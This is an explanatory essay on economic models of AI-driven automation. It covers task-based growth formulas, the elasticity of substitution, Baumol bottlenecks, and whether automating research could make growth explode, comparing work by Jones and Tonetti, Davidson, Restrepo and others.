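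The choice between these explanations depends partly on how tasks are counted. If work such as filling in spreadsheets counts as new tasks, f has risen less, and new work accounts for more of the steady growth. Otherwise, the falling cost of automated tasks must account for most of it.

### Why growth depends on the automation rate

Suppose machines are so plentiful in the tasks they do that only manual tasks limit output. Output per worker then equals effective labour per worker, which by the earlier formula is h × (1 / (1 − f))^(1/(1−σ)). The manual share, 1 − f, shrinks at the automation rate x, so:

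growth of output per worker = growth of h + x / (1 − σ)

The fewer tasks people still do, the more labour each remaining one gains when machines take over another. In an economy with 100 equally important tasks, if people do 50 and machines take over one, each of the other 49 gets about 2% more labour. If people do only five and machines take over one, each of the other four gets 25% more. When σ is 0.3, dividing these gains by 1 − σ makes them about 1.4 times as large.

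Growth from this source therefore stays constant as long as x does, however high f climbs, and speeds up only if x rises. This rule doesn't require unlimited machines, because Jones and Tonetti's equations give the same growth rate whenever the capital share is steady.

This offers another way to explain America's steady 2% growth. Jones suggests that electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from slowing. In the formula, each would have let machines take over enough additional tasks to keep x constant.

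Now suppose machines take over one percentage point of *all* tasks each year, so x rises as the manual share shrinks. The table shows how much automation then adds to annual growth in output per worker.

| Automated share f | Years since f was 20% | Automation rate x | Growth at σ = 0.1 | Growth at σ = 0.3 | Growth at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1.25% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 30 | 2% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 4% |
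| 80% | 60 | 5% | 5.6% | 7% | 10% |
| 90% | 70 | 10% | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| 95% | 75 | 20% | 22% | 29% | 40% |

Growth speeds up throughout, without sudden jumps. With a σ of 0.3, output per worker grows about sevenfold in the first 60 years and sevenfold again in the next 15. In the first 30 years, the growth rate rises by only about one percentage point, which would be easy to miss among booms and recessions. Jones similarly concludes that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of bottleneck tasks.

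The bottom rows assume that machines stay plentiful, which would require heavy investment. Jones and Tonetti start their simulations with capital worth 2.5 years of output, and 5% of that capital wears out each year. Maintaining that ratio means investing 20% of output when the economy grows 3% a year, but 85% when it grows 29%. Cheaper or better machines would reduce the investment needed. If investment still falls short, machines become the scarce input, the capital share rises towards 100%, and growth depends on how fast the economy can build more machines.

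But growth can also accelerate without a rise in the capital share. In another simulation by Aghion and colleagues, other technical progress adds 2% a year and f rises at the pace that keeps the capital share constant for 150 years. Growth accelerates throughout, because a higher f strengthens the same cycle of output and investment as in Zeira's model. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker uses a rising capital share as a sign of takeoff, but that indicator would not show this kind of acceleration.

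### How much automation added after 1950

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to past growth to estimate how much automation contributed to it in America. From 1950 to 2023, the productivity of labour in their production function, which includes the effect of concentrating workers on fewer tasks, grew 2.3% a year. Automation at 1.7% a year accounts for 2.4 percentage points (1.7 divided by 0.7). People getting better at their tasks and all other sources of productivity growth together account for the remaining −0.1 points or so.

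TFP grew 1.2% a year, so the machines' faster improvement must have added about 1.3 points. That improvement affected only automated tasks, which made up 35% of costs on average. Machines must therefore have improved at individual tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did. (Dividing the rounded published inputs, 1.3 and 0.35, gives 3.7.) The figure is a minimum because machines probably took over tasks that used more labour than average.

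The small improvement in people excludes gains from education, which the official statistics already count separately. Jones and Tonetti say that a graduate today would probably not be much better than one in 1950 at inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer.

They then calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 while existing kinds of machine kept improving at the same pace. The capital share would have fallen almost to zero, so further improvements in machines would have affected only a tiny part of total costs. TFP growth would have been about one percentage point a year lower, an 87% reduction.

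In the same exercise for single industries, freezing automation in 1987 removes 57% of TFP growth in motor vehicles, 50% in retail and in software, and 20% in computers. These losses are smaller mainly because the freeze lasts only 30 years. In agriculture, a freeze in 1950 removes 28%. Capital earns a much larger share of income there, so that share takes longer to fall towards zero.

The results for private business depend on both σ and x:

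| Assumption | Growth from workers and other sources, at most | Machines' lead over workers, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% a year | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% a year | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% a year | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, with x halved | 1.1% a year | 0.1 points | Not reported |

A loss of more than 100% means that TFP would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti defend their choice of 0.3 by citing studies of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ, because firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks. Throughout the range they test, automation accounts for more than half of TFP growth.

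The automation rate is a more serious weakness, because it comes from a language model's estimates. Halving it reduces the machines' minimum lead to almost zero. The rough allowance for new tasks in the last section brought x down to just under 1%, which would leave a minimum lead of about 0.4 points. With a minimum that low, the data no longer show that machines improved quickly, though they may still have done so.

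The main results have also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the machines' lead at five points or more and found that freezing automation would have removed essentially all TFP growth. A summary of their February talk attributed around half of past growth to automation, and the March draft attributed 87% to it.

The exercise also assumes that inventors would have kept improving the same machines at the same pace. If firms had been unable to automate new tasks, researchers would presumably have turned to something else, such as tools that help people work, so the true loss might have been smaller. The 87% is the share of measured growth that depended on extending machines to new tasks, but we can't infer from it how the economy would have grown without that automation.

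### Could the automation rate rise?

If σ is 0.3, x would have to reach 7% for automation to add 10% a year to output per worker. The manual share would then halve every ten years, compared with about every 40 years since 1950. For automation to add 30% a year, x would have to reach 21%, and the manual share would halve about every three years.

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and thinks that Jones and Tonetti's history is a poor guide to x. It argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 stop too early to show the effect. This is a fair objection to projecting the old rate forward, but the growth forecast depends mostly on a second claim, that robots will match typical human workers at general physical labour by about 2030. Bayesian Investor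 still expects bottlenecks after that, but mostly in things like energy rather than human labour.

Bottlenecks don't rule out explosive growth if automation is fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which this holds for an economy with a network of innovating sectors. Jones and Tonetti also let x rise in their simulations, because automated research produces better machines.

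Automation could also slow down as the remaining tasks get harder. *Data-Driven Automation*, by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, models machines that learn from data, which the economy produces as a by-product of doing each task. More data always helps, but with diminishing returns:

machine productivity in a task = constant × (data on the task)^η

The exponent η lies between 0 and 1. If the amount of capital stays fixed and tasks are complements, machines eventually take over almost everything, but the manual share declines according to a power law:

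1 − f is roughly proportional to t^(−η/(1−η))

With η at 0.2, the value in their numerical examples, the exponent on time t is −0.25, so each halving of the manual share takes 15 times as long as all the time before it. If the manual share fell to 4% after 20 years on this path, it would reach 2% only after 320 years. People keep the last tasks because machines, though able to do them, have too little data to do them cheaply.

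Early in the transition, the automated share of tasks, f, rises almost in a straight line, much as it would if it gained one percentage point a year. In one numerical example, automation slows once machines do about 95% of tasks, which is where growth would be fastest on the straight-line path.

However, the slowdown depends on capital being fixed. When the economy can invest in more machines, the same model produces explosive growth in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements and returns to data diminish steeply. Data accumulates without wearing out, improves existing machines and lets them do new tasks. Long-run wages still stagnate, because machines learn to do the work that would otherwise become more valuable. The power law is a reason to expect a long tail of manual tasks if investment lags, but it is not a general argument against acceleration.

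The model also treats a machine's economic productivity as the inverse of its error on training data, which Farboodi, Koh and Xia call a substantial assumption. It assumes that this data accumulates through ordinary work, but in practice AI companies also hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce it, so they don't have to wait.

The pace also depends on how much data from one task helps automate others. If all tasks are linked in this way, directly or through a chain of other tasks, machines eventually take over nearly all of them, even when tasks are close substitutes. But a few closely connected industries may automate quickly while others lag because their links to those industries are weak. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that getting better at coding can improve a model's general reasoning, but that he would like to see much more evidence of such transfer.

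## How tasks that resist automation limit the gain

A Haydn string quartet takes four players about 25 minutes, as it did in the 1780s, while a factory worker today produces many times as much as one did then. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why this makes concerts more expensive relative to factory goods. Musicians could take other jobs, so their pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, even though they still need the same time to play the same music. The same happens to nursing, teaching and other work whose productivity lags behind, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

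It can also slow the growth of a whole economy. Suppose people spend half their income on goods, where output per worker grows a steady 4% a year, and half on care, where it doesn't grow. Total output grows 2% a year at first. Care gets 4% more expensive each year relative to goods, but at a σ of 0.5 the ratio of goods to care that people buy rises only 2% a year, so care takes a growing share of their spending. That share reaches two thirds after 35 years, when growth is down to 1.3%, and four fifths after 70 years, when growth is 0.8%.

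### Unlimited software

Jones and Tonetti work out how much an economy would gain if machines could do some of its tasks in unlimited quantity. When σ is below 1, their output equation adds up one term for each task, and a term shrinks as the economy does more of that task. In a competitive market, each term's share of the sum equals the task's share of income. With unlimited output, the terms for the chosen tasks vanish. If those tasks earned a share s of all income, the sum falls to 1−s of its old size. Converting it back into output gives:

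new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and the formula works like a time budget. If software takes up 2% of the time needed to make everything, producing it instantly saves that 2%, and output rises by about 2%.

| Tasks done in unlimited quantity | Share of income | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 4% |
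| Cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 125% |
| All tasks that machines did in 2023 | 42% | 26% | 72% | 197% |

The figure for cognitive work assumes that such work earns half of labour's income, or about a third of total income. Jones and Tonetti report a gain of 18% when σ is 0.3, but their formula gives 19%. The last row uses the capital share for American private business. If σ were 1 or more, unlimited output of even one task would make total output infinite.

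Jones told Stanford alumni in May 2026 that infinite software would make us only 2% richer. This follows from the formula, but it is a poor forecast of what AI programmers will do, because the formula keeps the list of automated tasks fixed. Firms with unlimited software would use it to automate other work, such as the insurance claims in the earlier example, where programming was much of the cost. The 2% also covers only the publishing industries, which include software companies but not the programmers who work for banks and shops.

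Losing a small task can reduce total output far more than perfecting that task would raise it. With σ at 0.5, an attack that cut the output of software tasks by 99% would reduce total output by about two thirds. Jones concludes that weak links may delay the benefits of AI and bring its dangers forward, for example if someone used AI to hack the financial system.

### What happens if the workers move

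In the 19% case, the people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing once that work is automated. They earned half of all pay, so if they all moved to the remaining manual tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour on those tasks would double. Output would then rise by about 48% instead of 19%, even with no extra machines.

The effect is larger in an economy where people did every task to begin with. Concentrating everyone on the remaining tasks raises the exponent by one, and the ceiling is the multiplier on effective labour from the earlier formula:

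highest possible output / output without machines = (1/(1−f))^(1/(1−σ))

The first formula uses shares of income and this one uses shares of tasks, and confusing them can lead to large errors. In the language model's series, machines did 81% of tasks in American private business in 2023 but earned 42% of income. With the 42% share, the first formula implies that making those machines infinitely productive would add 26% to output at a σ of 0.3. Using 81% by mistake would imply that output doubled.

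The choice of exponent matters even more when few tasks remain. Jones and Tonetti use the smaller exponent to calculate the gain from automating 95% of tasks, and get a factor of 3.6 when σ is 0.3. The factor would be 72 if all workers moved to the remaining 5% of tasks.

Forecasters disagree about the value of σ in the second formula. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses the same formula with a best guess for σ of about 0.67.

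| Share of tasks automated | Gain from moving workers alone | Ceiling at σ = 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | Ceiling at σ = 0.67 (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 7 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 1,000 times |

Davidson agrees with Jones and Tonetti about the gain from moving workers, but they disagree about how far plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work. When machines do half of the tasks, this substitution multiplies the maximum gain by a further 4 for Davidson and only 1.35 for Jones and Tonetti. At 90% automation, Davidson's maximum gain is almost 40 times theirs.

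These are ceilings for unlimited machines, so actual output would be lower. Davidson makes a "wild guess" that unlimited AI doing all cognitive work, with no extra physical capital, would raise GDP about sixfold (the full report, cited earlier, gives about fourfold). That is far above Jones and Tonetti's 19%, but σ explains only part of the gap. The gain also depends on the share of income that cognitive work earns. With σ at 0.67, the income formula gives a factor of 2.25 if that share is a third and 4 if it is half, and Davidson defines cognitive work broadly enough to include a plumber's diagnosis of a leak.

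### The evidence on σ

The gain depends heavily on σ, but its value is poorly known. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates it from the effects of AI itself at 1.17, with a standard error of 1.64, which is consistent with anything from zero to above 4.

Modellers usually take a number from research on capital and labour. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), several models of AI-driven growth, including Davidson's, got their values of between 0.5 and 0.67 this way. Davidson calls the evidence for the choice only "weakly-relevant".

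In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias, for studies that relied on comparisons between countries, and for studies that left out the equation for how much capital firms choose to use. Jones and Tonetti also cite Oberfield and Raval (2021), who found 0.5 to 0.7, and Young (2025), who found about 0.4 to 0.5.

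All of these estimates should be higher than σ, because they can also include the effect of firms automating more tasks. If the corrected average of 0.3 is right, σ is below 0.3, and Jones and Tonetti's March value is on the high side. If σ is 0.2, unlimited cognitive work would add 11% to output. With Oberfield and Raval's range, σ could be 0.5 or a little more. Davidson's 0.67 is hard to defend as an elasticity between tasks unless the true elasticity between capital and labour is near the top of these estimates.

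Computers' share of income in American private business rose during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%, even though firms use vastly more computing. If σ were above 1, computing's share of income should have grown as it got cheaper. The share fell even though firms were also giving computers new tasks, which pushes it up, so the fall is good evidence that σ is below 1.

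This doesn't show how far σ is below 1. If computing became 100 times cheaper after 2000, then with a σ of 0.5 and no new uses, spending on it relative to everything else would have fallen by a factor of ten. It fell by about a third. Either new uses made up most of the difference, or σ is much closer to 1 (about 0.92 if there were no new uses). The series also comes from a 2024 release, so it misses most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

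### Batteries and the productivity slowdown

Bottlenecks can also hold back innovation. A carmaker with excellent engine software and safety sensors still can't build a good electric car if batteries haven't improved. In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023) propose this as an explanation for why American productivity has grown slowly since the 1970s despite rapid progress in computing and electronics. In their account, the battery became a bottleneck because other parts of the car improved.

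They tested the idea on 462 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007. For each industry, they measured its suppliers' average TFP growth and how much that growth varied between suppliers. A doubling of the variance was associated with TFP growth about 0.9 percentage points a year lower in the buying industry. The variance rose substantially over the period. They estimate that if it had stayed at its 1977–1987 level, manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast as it did between 1997 and 2007.

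A shock that hit suppliers and customers together could produce a similar pattern. To reduce this risk, Acemoglu and colleagues used innovation in other countries to predict which American suppliers would pull ahead, and got very similar results. They also found the pattern in patents, where prices can't explain it. They still call their evidence suggestive. It doesn't yield a value for σ, because it concerns how fast an industry can improve, not how much it produces with the technology it has. If they are right, uneven progress holds back growth in a way that Jones and Tonetti's formulas leave out.

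### Small changes and large ones

The ceilings assume that σ stays constant however lopsided the economy becomes. But economists estimate elasticities like σ from ordinary changes in wages and prices, and the formulas apply those estimates to changes of any size.

An estimate of σ below 1 near today's prices doesn't prove that output has a ceiling, because people might give up a task that seems essential at those prices if it became expensive enough. If waiters' pay rose by 10%, a restaurant owner would probably keep nearly all of them and charge more. If it rose a hundredfold, customers would fetch their own food, because there is a maximum they will pay for table service. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, give a mathematical example in which every task has such a maximum price. In that example, tasks are imperfect substitutes, yet none is essential, and unlimited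 growth in any one of them is enough for unlimited growth in output.

The history of computing is a partial answer, because the price of computing changed by far more than 10% and its share of income still fell. But computing was only a small part of the economy. The ceilings depend on what happens when nearly everything is cheap and a few human tasks are scarce, and no economy has been in that situation. A changing σ also would not necessarily make growth faster. In the projection for computer vision described earlier, AI and labour became harder to substitute for each other as AI spread.

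Coey makes a broader objection of this kind. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to data from the past 40 years or more, and Coey doubts that its parameters will stay the same now that AI is changing how people work and do research. That doubt is a good reason for wide error bars, but without a rival estimate it doesn't favour any particular value.

### More time to adjust

People also find substitutes more easily when they have more time. A hospital can do little about a shortage of nurses this month, but over twenty years it can redesign its wards to need fewer nurses. Long-run figures seem to support a higher elasticity. The American capital share stayed near a third for most of the twentieth century while capital per worker grew many times over, which is what an elasticity of 1 would produce.

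In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate more tasks over decades, which keeps the capital share up even when σ is 0.3. The rising automated share, f, already accounts for long-run flexibility, so raising σ as well would count it twice.

The answer is less complete when people stop needing a task. Haydn's quartet still takes four players 25 minutes, but a recording lets millions of people hear it without paying the players again. Jones and Tonetti could call this a new procedure for the old task of providing music. Someone who defines the task as playing live would say that listeners have found a substitute for it. These two descriptions of the same history give different values of both f and σ, which is another reason not to use one model's σ in another.

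### Aiming research at the bottleneck

A scarce task is expensive, so anyone who finds a way around it can earn a lot of money. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out this incentive. It has a single stock of ideas that makes machines better at every task they can do, with no way to concentrate research on the worst bottleneck. Coey expects strong incentives to concentrate research there, which would remove bottlenecks faster than the model allows.

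Acemoglu and colleagues describe several cases in which a new technology removed a bottleneck. Vacuum tubes were bulky, fragile and slow, which limited computers, telephones and audio equipment until the transistor replaced them. Satellite navigation removed a similar limit on finding one's position, and later made precision farming and ride-hailing possible. Lead-acid batteries charged slowly and wore out quickly. Nickel batteries were good enough for the first commercially successful hybrid car, the Toyota Prius of 1997, but it still relied mainly on its petrol engine. Only lithium-ion batteries made fully electric cars practical to mass-produce. The Farmall tractor, designed to take over the horse's remaining jobs, also fits this pattern.

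These successes took a long time. Inventors had a lithium-ion battery in 1973, decades before electric cars sold in large numbers. Jones cites the self-driving car, which has taken more than 20 years since DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005, even though the reward for solving the problem was obvious throughout.

Research doesn't always go to the bottleneck either. The number of American patents rose from 99,000 in 1990 to 208,000 in 2010, and about 87,000 of the increase came from computing, communications and electronics, which were already advancing fast. Companies consider how likely a project is to succeed as well as what success is worth, and bottlenecks are often the problems on which progress is hardest. The ability to direct research at bottlenecks is a strong reason to expect that most will eventually be overcome, but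 the record up to 2010 gives little reason to expect this to happen quickly. AI might change that by making hard problems easier, or by supplying enough research to cover the difficult fields too.

### Which bottlenecks last?

A temporary bottleneck slows growth until machines take over the task, and the ceiling then rises. Growth in that case depends on the automation rate, x, as well as σ. A permanent bottleneck also limits long-run growth. If people have to do 5% of tasks forever, growth in output per person eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines can eventually do everything, their model leads to explosive growth. If people always have some tasks left but the share they do shrinks towards zero, growth may or may not explode.

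Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that no bottleneck is permanent if computers can do any kind of work at some finite cost and computing power keeps growing without limit. Restrepo defines bottleneck work as work that must expand for output to grow forever, unless its price rises without limit. Possible examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. All other work is "supplementary" ("accessory" in the July 2025 draft), meaning that output can keep growing while the amount of this work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests that crafts, hospitality, design and academic economics could be supplementary.

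Firms automate a task when the computing needed to do it costs less than human labor. If only people did a bottleneck task, its supply would stay roughly fixed while everything else became plentiful. Its price would rise until it passed the cost of the computing, however high, and automation would begin. The price of supplementary work never rises that far, so people may go on doing it forever, but the cost of computing still limits their pay. If the computing that replaces an hour of a therapist's work costs $200, the therapist can't charge much more than that.

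Restrepo's category of bottlenecks is broader than the essential tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model. At any fixed value of σ, the price of a scarce task rises without limit as the rest of the economy grows, so every task is a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense. Work is supplementary only if there is a maximum price people will pay for it, as in the waiter example. Fortune (2026) described Restrepo's paper as arguing that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough, but the paper proves only that some supplementary work may stay with people.

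The conclusion depends heavily on its two conditions. Computing power has grown fast, but Thompson and colleagues point out that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Graphics chips kept improving quickly for longer, and better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have. But if progress in both chips and algorithms dwindled, computing could stop growing before it was cheap enough to replace people everywhere.

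Physical work is the usual candidate for a lasting bottleneck. Restrepo treats it like any other task, which computers can do with enough energy and processing power. But Bara (2025) argues in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* that handling objects and moving around take far more computing than reasoning. In Bara's numerical example, computing power grows by 22% a year, and machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. Between those two points, workers keep half of all income.

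The 80-year gap comes mostly from the assumed inputs. Bara assumes that an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work. The same paper's estimates allow a ratio as low as 100, in which case machines could do all the physical work after 35 years instead of 92. If computing power doubled every year, even a ten-million-fold increase would take only about 23 years. Restrepo's model already allows computing requirements to differ between tasks, so Bara's real addition is the possibility that machines can never do some essential physical task, however much computing power is available. Workers would then keep a share of income permanently, but Bara assumes this possibility without giving an example of such a task.

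Jones and Tonetti list some jobs that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades: helping someone with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor's 2030 forecast for robots covers whichever of these jobs the economy needs to grow. It argues that robots now mainly need better hardware, an ordinary engineering problem, and that the elasticity of substitution, σ, stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. σ would still matter for whatever was scarce instead, such as energy or, as Thompson and colleagues suggest, rare earth minerals. But machines can build power stations and dig mines, so these limits could rise much faster than the number of workers.

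Sport resists automation because spectators want to watch people compete. A robot that ran faster than any sprinter would not replace the sprinters. This limits growth only if people spend a growing share of their income on such things as they get richer. If there is a limit to what they will pay for a football match, athletes can keep their jobs without slowing growth. If people instead want ever more human care and company, Baumol's cost disease will slow growth however good the robots are.

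## Automating research and the feedback to growth

Research, like farming and weaving, is made up of tasks, such as choosing a question, running the experiment and analysing the results. Machines already do parts of this work. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists used to work out one at a time in the laboratory. If machines take over more research, better machines should arrive sooner, and bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy may not last as long.

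### How the loop works

When a firm automates a task, its costs eventually fall and the economy produces more. Part of the extra output pays for research, which makes machines better. Some of those machines become cheap enough to take over another task, and output rises again. Research also has a shorter feedback loop of its own, because engineers use today's computers to design the next ones.

Whether the loop makes growth speed up depends on β, which measures how fast research gets harder as a technology advances. If β for computer chips is 0.2, then once chips are 1% better, keeping the same rate of progress takes 0.2% more research. If σ is 1 and computers do 10% of the research tasks, the better chips add only 0.1% to research, so progress slows unless someone hires more researchers. If computers do 30% of the tasks, they add 0.3%, and progress keeps speeding up.

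The feedback from new technology to research predates AI. Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, points out that many of the great inventions since 1870 also improved the tools of science. American growth still stayed near 2% a year. He thinks research has weak links of its own: a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In the work by Aghion and colleagues, explosive growth was possible if machines took over both research and the production of goods. Two models from 2026 give very different estimates of how close the world is to that point.

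### One stock of ideas

Jones and Tonetti add research to their task model with one equation:

growth of Q = constant × R / Q^β

In the model, Q is the stock of ideas and R is research spending, a fixed share of total output. β is set at 3, following a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so after a 1% rise in the stock of ideas, it takes 3% more research to keep ideas growing at the same rate. The research budget buys the same mix of human and machine tasks as any other spending, so automation in the wider economy also automates research.

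In Jones and Tonetti's model, ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. A 1% rise in Q makes workers 0.5% better at their tasks. It makes machines 4.13% better when they fit the model to American private business, and 9.96% better when they fit it to the computer industry. Jones and Tonetti call the first version a continuation of historical patterns and the second a break with the past, in which machines of every kind improve as fast as computers did.

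The strength of the loop is a single number, Φ. If total output rises by 1% and research spending rises with it, Φ is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises as a result:

Φ = (workers' gain + capital share / labour share × machines' gain) / β

Each gain is the percentage increase that results from a 1% rise in ideas. The capital share settles at just over 36%, so capital earns about 0.57 times as much as labour. For private business, Φ is (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) / 3, or 0.95. For computers, it is (0.5 + 0.57 × 9.96) / 3, or 2.06.

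When Φ is below 1, each trip round the loop adds less than the one before. If the population grows 1% a year, total output grows by at least 1%, and the extra research adds 0.95% to output per person. That pays for research worth another 0.90%, and so on. The additions sum to 19% a year:

long-run growth of output per person = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

When Φ is above 1, each addition is larger than the last and the sum has no limit. Growth then explodes even if the population stays the same.

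The economy would approach the 19% rate over centuries, and the rate depends heavily on the inputs. With population growth of 0.2% a year, it would be 3.8%. It also depends on Φ being very close to 1, where small errors matter. The March draft's parameter table appears to swap two numbers that describe how quickly tasks get harder for machines. The printed values would give a capital share of 41% and a Φ of 1.14, which means explosive growth. Only switching them back reproduces the published results.

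### Growth in the simulations

Jones presented newer numbers from the same model in May 2026. The table compares them with the March draft.

| Result | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **If AI continues the pattern of private business** | | |
| Growth of income per person in 2075 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Income in 2060, compared with steady growth | 13% higher | 15% higher |
| **If all machines improve as computers did** | | |
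| Growth of income per person in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth of income per person in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Income in 2040, compared with steady growth | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Income in 2050, compared with steady growth | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

In the private-business version, whether machines will eventually be able to do every task hardly affects growth over the next 75 years. The growth paths look the same until late this century whether automation becomes complete, humans permanently keep 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero. The paths then separate, and in the third case growth keeps rising slowly.

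In the computer version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. That is slow for a Φ of about 2. If the whole economy behaved like a single quantity feeding on itself, the time to an explosion would be:

years = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

With a Φ of 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2%, this gives about 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40 because the economy must first automate its remaining manual tasks. Machines did 81% of tasks in 2023. Reaching 95% would take another 33 years at a constant automation rate of 4%, the initial rate in this version, or 79 years at the private-business rate of 1.7%.

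The simulations begin in 2020, and growth in the computer version is 4.2% from the start, more than twice the rate before the break. Actual growth did not jump like that in 2020, so the explosion is better read as coming about 40 years after machines everywhere start improving like computers, whenever that happens. Jones and Tonetti treat the two versions as extremes and expect the real path to be a mixture.

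Part of the mild acceleration in the private-business version may also have little to do with AI. The model matches past data only with a drag of 0.6% a year on productivity from sources other than workers and machines. Jones and Tonetti assume this drag slowly fades to zero. If half of it were gone by 2075, that would account for about 0.3 points of the 0.5-point rise in annual growth.

### How the results moved between versions

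Jones and Tonetti's forecasts for the next few decades have changed less than their conclusion about whether growth could explode. In January 2026, they projected that output would be 4% above trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060. In March, they lowered the 2060 figure to 13%. Coey used the January figures to illustrate how far economists' views are from those of AI researchers. But in the January version, returns to the feedback loop were strong enough for explosive growth once automation was taken into account. In March, they fell just short in the private-business version.

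An approximation in the March draft helps explain the change:

Φ ≈ (growth of h + x / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

Here h is workers' productivity at their tasks. With h growing 0.5% a year, an automation rate x of 1.7% and total output growing 3%, Φ is about 0.8 if σ is 0.1, about 1 if σ is 0.3, and 1.3 if σ is 0.5. Lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.3, as Jones and Tonetti did between January and March, therefore turns a clear explosion into a borderline case.

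The July version lowered σ again, to 0.2, and raised the automation rate to about 2% a year, according to Bayesian Investor. In the approximation, these two changes cancel out and Φ stays at about 1. The fast version had 13% growth in 2040, as in May.

Halving x has a larger effect. If language models overestimate past automation by a factor of two, Φ falls to about 0.57 and long-run growth is 1.3% a year. The feedback loop would then be too weak to maintain today's growth rate.

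### Several technologies that feed each other

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, divide research into sectors, each with its own technology and its own β. Progress in one sector raises productivity in the others. Better chips, for example, help programmers to find better algorithms, and both help engineers to design chips. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns:

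f₁/β₁ + f₂/β₂ + f₃/β₃ + … > 1

Each f is the share of tasks automated in one sector, and each β measures how strongly research in that sector runs into diminishing returns. A sector with a low β counts for more, because its technology keeps improving without much extra effort. The sectors' contributions also add up, so growth can explode even if no sector could cause this alone.

| Where machines take over tasks | Share needed for explosive growth |
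|---|---|
| Everywhere in the economy | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 20% |

The thresholds show how much each sector matters. Since automating 20% of hardware research is enough for an explosion, β for hardware must be about 0.2, as in the chip example above. Fully automating hardware research would therefore add about 5 to the sum, five times the amount required for an explosion. Including software research lowers the threshold only from 20% to 17%, which implies a β for software of very roughly 1. Including the rest of the economy lowers it to 13%, so fully automating the rest of the economy would add less than 2 to the sum.

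These percentages measure something different from the 81% of tasks that machines already did in 2023. At a σ of 1, shares of tasks are also shares of cost, and only about 3% of income in American private business goes to computers. That is far below 13%, so the thresholds don't imply that computing should already have caused an explosion.

In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fitted to trends in AI progress, machines take over all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Growth reaches a singularity, the point at which the mathematics gives infinite output, within six years. The 5% matters because, using the β values above, software contributes about 1 to the sum, which is borderline. The 5% of hardware research adds 0.25 and the 5% elsewhere adds a little under 0.1, which takes the total clearly past 1.

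An economy can pass the threshold for an explosion and still be decades away from one. Suppose chips improve by 35% a year, the number of human researchers stays the same, and only hardware research is automated. With a β of 0.2, the time to an explosion is 1 / ((f − 0.2) × 0.35) years, where f is the share of that research done by machines. That is 57 years if f is 25%, about 10 years if it is 50%, and less than 4 if it is 100%. The six-year result assumes that a whole field of research is automated, so it is a poor guide to the timing in an economy that has only just reached 13%.

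### How fast automation must advance

The thresholds and the six-year simulation all assume that σ is 1. At that value, machines that do 20% of the research tasks can raise total research without limit as they become more productive. When σ is below 1, the tasks that people still do limit total research. By the formula in the last section, if σ is 0.3 and machines never do more than 20% of the tasks, even infinitely productive machines can raise research only 1.4-fold, so the feedback loop eventually stops.

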